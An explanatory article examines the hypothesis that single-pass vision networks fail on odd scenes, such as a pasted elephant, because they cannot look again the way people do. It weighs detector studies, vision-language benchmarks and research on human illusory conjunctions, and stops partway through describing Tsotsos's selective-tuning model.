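# Why vision networks do not take a second glance: single-pass processing and human re-examination of confusing scenes

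## What is a second glance, and what does a single pass leave out?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains and where they are. Most computer vision systems are neural networks, long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on example images. In the standard design, called feedforward or single-pass, information moves once from input to output and never returns to an earlier layer. In human vision, by contrast, the visual areas of the brain send signals back to one another, attention moves around a scene, and the eyes return to things that did not make sense the first time.

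In 2018, Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reported a hypothesis linking this difference to a particular kind of machine error. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room. An object detector, which outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object it finds, missed the elephant, mislabelled it, or stopped reporting other objects in the room. The researchers' "good guess" at the cause, as Quanta presented it, was that people can tell when a scene is confusing and look again, while most networks have no way to do so.

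In an accompanying thought experiment, someone glimpses a circle and a square, one red and one blue, and then has to name the colour of the square. People would probably mix up the two colours, but they would also probably realise they were confused, ask for another look, and use it to check the square's colour. John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University who co-authored the elephant study, put the idea this way: "I have to go backwards to see where I might have made an error."

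In the thought experiment, the viewer sees the shapes a second time, so new light reaches the eye, whereas Tsotsos's remark is about signals running backwards through a visual system that already has its input. A second glance, in the broad sense that covers both, is any further processing of all or part of an image, guided by the result of a first pass.

### One photograph, two networks

Suppose the living-room photograph, at 224 by 224 pixels, is fed to a convolutional network, the type that dominated computer vision in 2018. The first layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture. Each filter responds strongly wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and its responses form a grid called a feature map. The second layer slides its own filters over those maps, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before. The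 patch of the picture that a unit depends on is called its receptive field. With 3 by 3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second, and 2*n* + 1 after *n* such layers.

Pooling layers make the image region each unit draws on grow faster. A typical pooling layer replaces each 2 by 2 block of a feature map with its largest value, so one step on the new, smaller grid covers two steps on the old one. Pooling also discards some information about exact position. Designers accept that loss because, as Rosenfeld and colleagues note, pooling saves computation and makes the output less sensitive to certain spatial deformations. By the last layers, each unit can draw on a large part of the photograph. The network converts the final values into scores for chair, couch, person and the rest, and then the computation stops. If "chair" and "couch" come out nearly tied, the network has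 no way to return to the filter responses that produced the tie. Tsotsos compared this arrangement to a pipeline.

A vision transformer reaches its output by a different path. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of height *H* and width *W* into square patches *P* pixels wide, which gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches. For the living room, with 16-pixel patches, that makes 196. A trained projection turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and serves to collect the answer. The whole sequence then goes through a stack of blocks, 12 in the smallest version and 32 in the largest. Block number ℓ computes

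$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here *z* stands for the full set of tokens and LN for a rescaling step. MSA is self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The blocks run once each, in increasing order of the index ℓ. The class token's final state gives the label.

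Unlike convolution, self-attention is global, so the patch with the lamp can affect the patch with the chair in the first block. A convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from the two. In both, information moves from earlier layers to later ones.

### Why self-attention does not re-examine anything

The name suggests a person concentrating on part of a scene. The operation itself is a weighted average. Each token yields a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, and the network computes

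$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Attention compares one token's query with every token's key, divides the results by the square root of the key length *d*ₖ, turns them into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. All tokens are updated at the same time. The network does not go back to the pixels, and no result from block 9 reaches block 3.

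Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that "self-attention" is the wrong name. On their analysis, each block groups tokens by similarity, so a token for a piece of red sofa moves towards other tokens that resemble it. A transformer block does this once, while relaxation labelling, an older family of algorithms, repeats this kind of update until the labels across an image agree. They also tested five families of vision transformer. When rows of shapes differed in a single feature such as hue or orientation, nearly every layer separated the two groups. When an image contained one odd item among many similar ones, the attention modules generally gave more weight to the similar items or the background, whereas a person's attention goes to the odd item.

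Tsotsos is the main advocate of the second-glance hypothesis, so he is not a neutral judge. But the architectural half of the argument doesn't depend on him, because anyone can check it against the equations. The grouping half is less secure. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that a token can also benefit from attending to tokens unlike itself, because these supply context. This changes what the mixing is useful for, but not its direction.

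### Loops and depth

One could object that a transformer already takes a second look at the image, because block 9 works on the output of block 8.

A single pass leaves out recurrence, meaning connections within a layer (lateral) or from a later to an earlier layer (top-down) that let a network or brain area process its own output again. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) take a feedforward network with three stages, add both kinds of connection, and run it for three time steps. Laying those steps out in a row gives a longer feedforward network in which many of the connections are exact copies of one another. Engineers call this unrolling, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite time. In *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, Kreiman and Serre give the simplest case, in which one recurrent layer that runs for *N* steps computes the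 same thing as a feedforward network of *N* + 1 layers with identical weights.

So the objection has some force. A deep single-pass network can carry out the same succession of refinements as a loop, but it cannot vary their number. Computational depth is the number of successive processing steps between input and output, whether they come from layers or from repeated loops. The architecture of a 12-block transformer fixes that number, so a blank wall gets as many steps as a cluttered living room. A recurrent network can keep running when an image is hard. It also reuses the same hardware on each loop, while the equivalent unrolled network needs a separate copy of every stage.

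Some researchers have put loops into transformers. The model in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) computes self-attention from the current image and feedback from an internal memory shaped by earlier inputs. The paper credits top-down influence and recurrent feedback for the model's resemblance to primate attention.

### Three ways people look again

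The fastest kind of second glance in people happens while the eyes stay still. During a fixation, a pause of the eyes on one point, the ventral stream can rework what it has received. This stream is the chain of brain areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) that supports object recognition. The wiring for this reworking is plentiful, with one or several non-feedforward connections alongside every feedforward one, according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. Kreiman and Serre assign roughly the first 150 milliseconds after an image appears to a mainly feedforward phase and the time after that to feedback, but they stress that the split is only approximate. It can't be exact, because single exchanges between areas are much quicker. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites delays as short as 10 milliseconds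 for feedback to the next area down.

These signals count as a second glance only if the result of the first pass steers them. *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?* (2026) conjectures that it does, and that feedback signals adapt to the ongoing recognition while the first sweep is much less flexible.

A slower kind is a covert shift of attention, which means concentrating on another part of the scene without moving the eyes. In *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation* (Lee and Carrasco, 2026), twelve adults stared at the centre of a screen and judged the tilt of a striped patch off to one side. If an eye tracker detected that their gaze had strayed 1.5 degrees or more, the trial stopped and they repeated it later. They still did better after a cue to the right place, and worse after a cue to the wrong one. This voluntary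 attention takes about 300 milliseconds to deploy and can last for many seconds. Involuntary attention, which a sudden event triggers, peaks at about 120 milliseconds and then fades.

Both figures measure time from a cue that the experimenter supplies. Someone who shifts attention because a first impression made no sense has to form that impression first, so the real total is longer. Involuntary shifts of attention barely fit the definition of a second glance, since the stimulus triggers them and no earlier conclusion guides them.

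The remaining kind is a new fixation, the only one of the three that brings in detail the eye did not have before. Peripheral vision is blurry, so each fixation brings a new region into focus, as *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs* explains. An eye movement normally takes at least 200 milliseconds to execute, according to *The Effects of Spatial Endogenous Pre-cueing across Eccentricities*. *The visual system does not operate like a camera* reports that the jump itself, called a saccade, lasts only tens of milliseconds and that the intervals between jumps vary widely. The fixation that follows lasts about 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to a description by the psychologist Keith Rayner quoted in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* A deliberate extra look at one spot therefore takes about half a second from start to finish.

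The three overlap in ordinary viewing and can be separated only in the laboratory. Voluntary attention takes about as long to deploy as a whole fixation lasts, and a covert shift of attention usually contributes to an eye movement towards the same place.

The distinction matters more for machines, because a feedforward network given the same pixels twice will normally produce the same output twice. To be useful, a second look has to change the network's internal state (the counterpart of recurrence), the weight it gives to different regions (attention), or the pixels themselves, for example by enlarging one corner of the original photograph (a new fixation).

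Something also has to decide when a second look is worth the time. Kreiman and Serre suggest a decision stage, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, that checks whether the first sweep gave enough information to answer. If it didn't, the stage can send feedback to lower areas or wait for slower lateral signals. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an artificial version by Spoerer and colleagues, a recurrent network that stops once the uncertainty in its class scores drops to a set level, so it finishes early on easy images. Such a rule helps only when mistakes come with low confidence. It would not trigger a second look in a detector that labels an elephant "chair" with 95 per cent confidence. Quanta Magazine noted in 2018 that single-pass networks are fairly simple to train, whereas a network that could look twice would also need a way to tell when to do so.

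### Vision-language models

Chat systems that accept pictures complicate the contrast. A vision-language model answers questions about an image in text. In the usual design, an image encoder, often a vision transformer, runs once to turn the image into visual tokens, each a vector that represents one small patch. A language model then receives these tokens along with the question and writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time.

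Each time the language model generates a word, it can attend to the visual tokens again, with weights that depend on the question and the text so far. If the answer begins "next to the sofa there is", the patches beside the sofa can get more weight in the next step. This loop runs over a stored record of the image, and the encoder does not run again. If the tokens don't distinguish a cup from a vase in the far corner, attending to them repeatedly won't recover the difference.

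In some systems, the model can also output the coordinates of a region. Software then crops that region from the original picture and enlarges it, and the encoder produces new tokens from it. This is the closest machine counterpart to a new fixation, and it counts as a second glance whenever the model's earlier output determined the region.

### Two claims in one hypothesis

Brittleness means making large errors when an image changes in ways that hardly affect human recognition. The 2018 hypothesis contains two claims about brittleness that need different evidence.

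One claim is that vision networks lack a second glance, which can be settled by looking at their architecture. The claim is true of standard convolutional networks and plain vision transformers, but not of networks with suitable feedback loops or vision-language models that choose their own crops.

The other is that this lack causes the brittleness, and here the wording has become stronger than the evidence supports. Rosenfeld and colleagues listed several possible causes and named interference between the features of different objects as "perhaps the root cause". They suggested that selective tuning, Tsotsos's theory of how a top-down pass suppresses irrelevant signals, ought to help, but they did not test it. Quanta Magazine began with the "good guess" and a few paragraphs later stated flatly that the human double take "explains why neural networks fail when scenes get weird". By 2019,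 Quanta Magazine's *Computers and Humans ‘See’ Differently. Does It Matter?* was stating that the missing double take "leads computer vision systems to fail spectacularly" at even some simple tasks. No new experiment accompanied the stronger wording, and the same piece called a different feature of human vision, its slow maturing over childhood and adolescence, subtler and more important.

Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. Researchers can give a network a second look while holding its computational depth constant and see whether the errors go away, or they can prevent people from taking a second look and see whether they start to make the network's mistakes. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that people and macaques accurately recognise objects in pictures shown for less than 100 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move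 to a second point. A new fixation is therefore not necessary for everyday object recognition. Recurrence could still be necessary, because the brain can keep processing a picture after it has left the screen.

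## What went wrong when an elephant was pasted into a living room?

The living-room photograph came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of everyday photographs with outlines and labels for objects in 80 categories. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the outlines to cut an elephant out of another COCO photograph, then pasted it into the living room without changing any other pixels. They ran an object detector on the edited image, moved the elephant and ran the detector again. The detector had been trained on COCO, so it had learned to recognize elephants, chairs and books.

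The network failed to detect the elephant in several positions, and elsewhere its confidence changed sharply as the elephant moved. It labeled the elephant a chair in one position and, Quanta Magazine reported, sometimes a sheep. It also made errors about the rest of the room. It stopped detecting a cup and some books, and it relabeled a chair as a couch. Errors like these occurred even when the elephant was far from the affected objects.

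This detector was the best of the five in the study. Its mean average precision, a standard summary of how completely and accurately a detector finds, boxes and labels objects, was 43 per cent on COCO. The other four scored between 21 and 37 per cent.

To check that the elephant was not an isolated case, Rosenfeld and colleagues picked pairs of photographs at random, cut an object out of one and moved it across the other in steps of 10 pixels. A typical pair produced about a thousand test images. When they added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs, the best detector found the keyboard with high confidence but labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in another position, it reported a couch in the space under the table. The researchers sorted the results by how many new categories had appeared, so the printed examples probably overrepresent large effects.

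Detectors arguably shouldn't have to cope with combinations of objects they never saw in training, so the researchers also copied objects within a single photograph, where everything already belonged together. They still got errors. For example, a cow's foot near a television was labelled a remote control. In a preliminary check on Google's text-reading service, moving a pasted keyboard changed the reading of a distant sign from "dog bi" to "La Cop".

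### How often it happened

For the statistics, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 photographs and moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the boxes from before and after the paste. Two boxes can form a pair only if they have the same label, and each pair gets a weight equal to the overlap of its boxes, which is 1 if they coincide. Out of all possible pairings, they took the one with the largest total overlap. The score for the position is

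$$S = \frac{\text{sum of the overlaps of matched boxes}}{\max(\text{detections after} - 1,\ \text{detections before})}$$

The "− 1" stops the detection of the elephant itself from lowering the score.

Suppose the detector reports five objects in the original room: a person, a television, a book, a chair and a cup. After the paste it again reports five, including the elephant. The person, television and book match their old boxes with overlaps of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. The detector now labels the chair a couch, so it matches nothing, and the cup is no longer detected. The overlaps add up to 2.83. Excluding the elephant, there were five objects before the paste and four after, so we divide by the larger count, 5, to get an *S* of about 0.57. A position counts as affected when *S* falls below a chosen threshold. This one is affected at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5, even though the detector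 has lost or renamed two of the five objects.

The table gives the average percentage of positions that counted as affected.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, with labels ignored in matching | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
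| Pasted object covers no original object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

The figure of 75.6 per cent uses a threshold of 0.99, at which a position counts as affected even if the boxes shift by only a few pixels. Ignoring the labels hardly changes the figure. At 0.5, where the detections have to change a good deal before a position counts, the figure is 20.6 per cent, and about a quarter of those positions would have passed if labels were ignored.

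Much of the damage also happens where the pasted object hides part of something else, which could confuse a person too. Where it hides nothing, the share of affected positions drops to 4.5 per cent at the 0.5 threshold and 22.4 per cent at 0.99. The 4.5 per cent is puzzling because the original objects at those positions look exactly as they did before.

These numbers measure only the effect on the original objects, so they do not show how often a detector missed or misnamed the pasted elephant. Twenty-nine photographs is also a small sample, and moving an object by 5 pixels gives a nearly identical image, so the thousands of test images provide far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated photographs.

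The study also had no human comparison group. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed that people would cope, citing work by the psychologist Irving Biederman as evidence that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. People might use the extra time for a second look, or their first look might take longer.

### The cat that became a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues demonstrated their favoured explanation, feature interference from other objects or the background, on one picture containing a partly visible cat. They used YOLOv3, a fast detector that was not among the original five, and it labelled the cat a zebra.

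They left the cat's pixels alone and changed the others. First they blanked everything outside the detected box, and the label stayed "zebra". Then they also blanked the non-cat pixels inside the box, and the label became "cat". So something next to the cat, inside its box, had been contributing to the "zebra" label. Finally they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

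The detector's design makes this possible in two ways. The detector pools features over a rectangular box, which includes some background along with the cat. Units in the later layers also have large receptive fields, so the pooled features contain information from outside the box.

The demonstration shows that interference can happen, but one picture isn't enough to tell how often it causes errors like those in the elephant scene. Blank areas and random noise are also unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, so the fills themselves may affect the network's output.

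Blanking everything except the cat corrected the label without any change to the network, and it is roughly what an ideal second glance would do. But the experimenters already knew which pixels belonged to the cat. A network taking a second glance on its own would have to find those pixels from a first pass that had produced the label "zebra".

### Other suspects

Rosenfeld and colleagues discussed several other causes, including the sensitivity of pooling layers to small shifts and non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step in many detectors. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and deletes the others. Suppose a strong "chair" box has been suppressing a weaker "couch" box. If the elephant hides part of the chair, the chair box's score drops and the couch box may remain, and it may then suppress a third box further away. A chain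 like this could spread a local change across the room without any mixing of features.

But the chain they describe starts with the pasted object hiding something, so it is a poor explanation for what happened when the elephant covered none of the objects originally detected.

Context is harder to rule out as a cause. A detector that has learned which things appear together may fail to recognize an elephant because of its surroundings. Copying objects within one photograph also caused errors, so an unusual combination of objects isn't necessary. But some of those errors, such as the remote control next to the television, do look like learned associations.

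The detector might also be reacting to the pasted edges, because cutting an object out along its outline leaves an abrupt border that photographs rarely contain. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, ran some small checks on this with Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes. Given the prompt "object on the street", it detected plain white ovals in 175 of 179 street scenes and grey ones in 162. When the researchers instead pasted in patches of the road surface, which also have sharp edges, it detected only 1 of 16. A visible border alone therefore seldom produced a detection, but this does not settle whether borders can hide a real object.

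In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. D-FINE-X, a current detector trained on COCO, found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the edited front-camera images. So inserting an object doesn't by itself make a modern detector miss it. However, these objects had shadows and correct perspective, and pedestrians and cars are expected on a road.

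A model can also detect an object without responding to it. The six driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested failed to avoid a collision in most cases. Two of them often described the inserted pedestrian in their written reasoning but then mostly drove on.

None of the detectors in the 2018 study had a second pass, so the experiment could not show whether one would have removed the errors.

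### Do newer detectors still do this?

Street scenes with odd objects remain difficult. Mütze and colleagues tested Grounding DINO, three other open-vocabulary detectors and Faster R-CNN, an older design with a fixed list of categories. They started from 179 photographs of real obstacles on roads and had an image generator replace each obstacle with a strange hybrid, described by up to four random dictionary words. After they removed failed attempts by hand, 3,539 images remained.

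With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 16 per cent of the generated objects and 14 per cent of the real ones. With "something on the street", it missed 54 and 44 per cent. The wording of the prompt affected Grounding DINO's miss rate far more than whether the object was real. Faster R-CNN missed 38 per cent of the generated objects and 79 per cent of the real ones.

Position also mattered, as it had for the elephant. Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each of several scenes, with a different object at a random point on the road in each copy. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular regions. The misses still clustered when the object was always a robot, so differences between objects were not the reason. Where they clustered depended on the scene, the prompt and the detector.

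In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each COCO photograph with something from a randomly chosen category. Of the nearly 74,000 images on which three vision-language models agreed, 88 per cent had an object that did not fit its scene. Yang and colleagues then ran four detectors on 1,000 images that people had checked for successful insertions. The best, YOLOv8x, found 68 per cent of the inserted objects, and Grounding DINO found 39 per cent. Without the same detectors' scores on untouched objects, it's hard to say how much the misses were due to context and how much to imperfect drawing.

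*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) most carefully separates the effect of moving an object from the effect of changing its background. It tested five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR. Moving a single object within its own photograph and filling the gap it left did little harm on average. When the object was kept and the whole background was replaced with a different real scene, misses rose by 90 per cent in the least affected detector and by 227 per cent in the most affected, while false detections fell by between 33 and 61 per cent. The detectors mostly failed to report objects, rather than mislabelling them as in calling an elephant a chair.

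To measure how well an object *o* fits a place *p*, Zlotnikov and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 P(o,p) - \log_2\big(P(o)P(p)\big)}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

*P*(*o*,*p*) is how often the two occur together, and *P*(*o*) and *P*(*p*) are how often each occurs overall. The value is near 0 when they occur together about as often as chance predicts, and it approaches 1 when they nearly always occur together. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

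Detectors did worst when object and background fitted badly, and best when they fitted moderately rather than very well. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a very familiar setting creates narrow expectations about lighting, size or arrangement, which a pasted object violates. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in unedited COCO photographs, where misses were 29 to 66 per cent higher among the worst-fitting fifth of objects than among the middle fifth. Pasting can't explain the result in those photographs, and the pattern in the edited images persisted when the researchers changed how they blended object and background.

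They found that on the worst-fitting backgrounds, the share of objects that received any candidate box in roughly the right place, whatever its confidence, fell by 22.5 per cent. When there was a candidate, its confidence fell by only about 3 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the loss. So a rule that triggers a second look when confidence is low would often fail here too, because there is no uncertain detection to trigger it.

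Zlotnikov and colleagues improved a YOLO detector without adding a second pass, by retraining it on COCO plus about 11,000 images with altered backgrounds or with moved, turned or resized objects. Misses on ordinary photographs fell by 9 to 21 per cent, depending on the type of alteration, and results on altered images also improved. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the training data.

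### Vision-language models and out-of-place objects

Vision-language models might do better, since they have read about many odd situations. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested 18 of them and two open-vocabulary detectors on unedited COCO photographs, asking whether a particular object was in the picture.

Li and colleagues began with a pilot of 50 questions about objects that suited their scenes, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. The researchers then kept the same photographs and correct answers but changed the object in each question. Some questions were now about an object that was present but did not suit the scene, and others were about an object that suited the scene but was absent. The scores fell to between 58 and 61, where flipping a coin would give about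 50.

The full benchmark has 2,000 questions. For questions about objects in a photograph, GPT-5 received a list of the larger objects, but not the picture, and judged whether a smaller object was likely to be there too. Objects it judged unlikely became candidates. For questions about absent objects, a model that matches images with text picked things that would have suited the scene. The table shows the two best vision-language models and both detectors.

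| System | Overall F1 | Present objects found (%) | Absent objects rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 79.55 | 74.55 | 84.68 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 78.61 | 70.88 | 88.62 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 72.48 | 91.70 | 55.10 |
| OWLv2 | 72.02 | 63.10 | 81.40 |

GPT-5 missed almost three in ten of the objects that were there, including a prominent train in an office. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro found far more of them, but it also reported nearly half of the objects that were not there.

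This selection favours small objects, which are harder to see in any setting. Li and colleagues therefore compared ORIC's objects with objects of similar size in POPE, an older test whose objects mostly suit their scenes. GPT-5 found 94 per cent of the large objects in POPE and 84 per cent of those in ORIC, so size explains only part of the drop.

Asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step lowered its score slightly, to 78.46. Further training on 600 similar questions raised the score to 82.79. Most of that gain came from rejecting absent objects, a rate that rose by about five points. The rate for finding objects that were present but unexpected, such as the elephant, rose by little more than one point.

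Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, included the human comparison that the 2018 study lacked. They generated pictures that break ordinary expectations, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom or a cat towering over city buildings. Five people removed mismatched images and questions that anyone could answer without looking. They also removed cases where the answer depended on a minor detail, so small details probably don't explain the models' errors. On the remaining 4,698 multiple-choice questions, people scored 96.04 per cent and the best commercial model scored about 60 per cent. The questions cover colour, number and spatial position as well as identity, so the gap reflects more than a failure to notice misplaced objects. The accuracy scores can't show how much of the human lead depends on looking twice.

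## Why might one pass mix up the features of different objects?

We can work through the thought experiment about the coloured square and circle as a small calculation. Suppose one picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and another has the same shapes with the colours swapped. Suppose also that a small network has detectors for red, blue, square and circle at every position, and that its last layer keeps only the strongest response from each type of detector across the whole picture.

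| What the last layer pools over | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle, whole picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square and red circle, whole picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First picture, square's region only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second picture, square's region only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two whole pictures give the same list, so the network cannot recover the colour of the square from that list. A system that analyses features separately must also work out which ones belong together, which is known as the binding problem.

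A second pass solves the problem here because the earlier layer still holds the position of the strongest "square" response. If the network goes back to that layer, sets every response outside the square's region to zero and pools again, only the square's colour is left. The result is the third row for the first picture and the fourth row for the second.

Real networks pool more gradually, so they blend features from neighbouring objects but keep some information about position. Rosenfeld and colleagues connected the interference in their detectors with the binding problem, and noted that Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, had discussed experiments on it in 1961.

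### Illusory conjunctions

If human vision also analyses features separately, people who can't attend to each object should sometimes combine the wrong features. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) makes this prediction. It proposes that people must attend to each item in turn whenever only a combination of features, such as green and T-shaped, distinguishes the possible objects.

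Treisman and Schmidt tested the prediction in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted 2012). They briefly showed viewers a row of coloured letters and two digits. Viewers had to report the digits first, which was meant to stop them attending to each letter, and then any coloured letters they had seen. According to Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, viewers matched a colour with the wrong letter on about one-third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination. The researchers called these errors illusory conjunctions.

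Some of those errors could have been guesses. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes another of their experiments, which gives a way to estimate how many. Viewers saw three coloured letters between two black digits, reported the digits, and then said whether a particular target, such as a red N, had been there. Some displays had both of the target's features, but on different letters (a green N, a red X and a blue S). Others had only one of the features (a green N, a brown X and a blue S). Viewers wrongly reported the target in 35 per cent of the first kind and 22 per cent of the second, and they detected a real target 68 per cent of the time. So wrong combinations account for about 13 of the 35 percentage points, and misread colours or guessing for the rest.

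In Prinzmetal's experiment, twelve people looked for a plus sign among circles, some of which contained a short line, with exposures averaging 80 milliseconds. They reported a non-existent plus in 18.5 per cent of displays with one vertical and one horizontal line, but in only 6 per cent of displays with two parallel lines. The error was also more common when the two lines lay in the same visual group of circles than when they lay in different groups the same distance apart (22 against 15 per cent). The visual system had apparently done some grouping before it combined the lines incorrectly. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* likewise argues that features outside precise attention do not form an undifferentiated "feature soup".

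### How good is the human evidence?

Later work casts doubt on the idea that illusory conjunctions result directly from a lack of attention. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, point out that most experiments placed the objects close together, so the errors may come from crowding, in which neighbouring objects away from the centre of gaze interfere with one another. In one such experiment, people made the errors whether the letters stayed up for 150 milliseconds or 15 seconds, and whether or not they had a second task. Crowding still fits the idea that nearby features interfere, but in this experiment the errors persisted even when people had plenty of time to attend to the letters.

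Errors that mix the features of widely separated letters are better evidence for the theory, but they are harder to produce. Henderson and McClelland found no effect in several early experiments, and got it reliably only after closely copying a design by Cohen and Ivry. The effect disappeared when participants reported the letter before the digits. When a cue after the display indicated which to report first, the effect was weaker but still present in letter-first reports. So memory errors probably explain some illusory conjunctions, but not all. A critique, *Illusory conjunctions*, notes that Treisman and Schmidt's comparison between loaded and unloaded attention also changed the exposure time, the delay before the report, and the viewers' uncertainty about where to look.

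Treisman found that looking for a green T among green and brown letters took about 60 milliseconds longer for each extra letter, which could mean that attention checks the letters one at a time. But *The Lower Visual Search Efficiency for Conjunctions Is Due to Noise* attributes this kind of slowdown to noise in the visual signals.

*Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features* (Hann, 1994) tested whether a vertical and a horizontal line really merge when people report an illusory plus sign. If they do, the viewer should count one object fewer. People who reported an illusory plus did not count fewer objects, which is a problem for a theory in which features are not tied to their locations. They were also less confident about an illusory plus than about a real one, which gives some support to the thought experiment's claim that people can tell when they have mixed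 something up.

Treisman herself called feature integration theory "certainly too simple and also certainly wrong in some respects" in 1988 (quoted in Kristjánsson and Egeth, 2019, *How feature integration theory integrated cognitive psychology, neurophysiology, and psychophysics*). People do miscombine features under some conditions, but it is much less certain that a lack of attention causes these errors.

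### The cost of looking for anything, anywhere

Tsotsos arrived at the second pass by asking how much computation vision requires. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (1989) showed that when knowledge of the target guides a visual search, the time grows in proportion to the number of items on display. Without that guidance, the problem is NP-complete in the size of the image, so no known method stays fast on every large case. *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990) concluded from such analysis that vision can't be purely bottom-up, and that it becomes manageable only through approximation and careful use of limited resources.

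Tsotsos (2017), in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, restates the argument with a simple worst case. The task is to decide whether some pattern occurs in an image, without using any knowledge of the pattern to narrow the search. Someone looking for a hexagon in a sky full of stars has this problem, because any subset of the stars might form it. Trying every possibility takes time of the order of

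$$O(P^2 \cdot 2^P \cdot 2^M)$$

where *P* is the number of pixels and *M* is the number of feature types, such as colour and texture. Each comparison costs up to *P*² steps, there are 2 to the power *P* subsets of pixels, and each pixel has 2 to the power *M* subsets of features. An image of 3 by 3 pixels has 512 subsets. For the living room at 224 by 224 pixels, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

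No brain could do this, so Tsotsos looks for ways to shrink the problem. If the system considers only compact regions, of every size and at every position, the 2 to the power *P* subsets fall to about *P*^1.5, or roughly 11 million for the living room. If it considers only the *M*′ feature types that matter for the task, the total becomes

$$O(2^{M'} \cdot P^{3.5})$$

Two further steps reduce the work. A pyramid, a stack of layers with fewer and fewer positions, lets the search begin on a small, coarse version of the image. Attention then selects one or a few regions, and if the first candidate is wrong, the system moves on to the next.

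Considering only compact regions reduces the computation by far the most, and an ordinary convolutional network already does this in a single pass. Attention reduces it much less in the formula. The complexity argument therefore shows that a visual system has to take shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a second look must be one of them.

The case for a second look comes from two problems that the pyramid causes. Units near the top have large receptive fields, so they respond to an object together with its surroundings. Tsotsos calls this the context problem, and the cat that YOLOv3 labelled a zebra is an example. Signals from two objects also spread out as they move up the pyramid, and units respond to a mixture of both where the signals overlap, which he calls crosstalk. Both problems get worse when objects are close together, and many laboratory experiments avoid them by using a few simple,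 well-spaced shapes.

### Selective tuning, step by step

Selective tuning is Tsotsos's proposal for removing this interference. For the red square and the blue circle, it would work like this:

1. **Upward pass.** The picture goes through all the layers once. If the viewer already knows what to look for, a downward signal has suppressed irrelevant places and features beforehand.
2. **Competition at the top.** The strongest unit in the top layer wins. Suppose it responds to squares, and that its receptive field covers both shapes.
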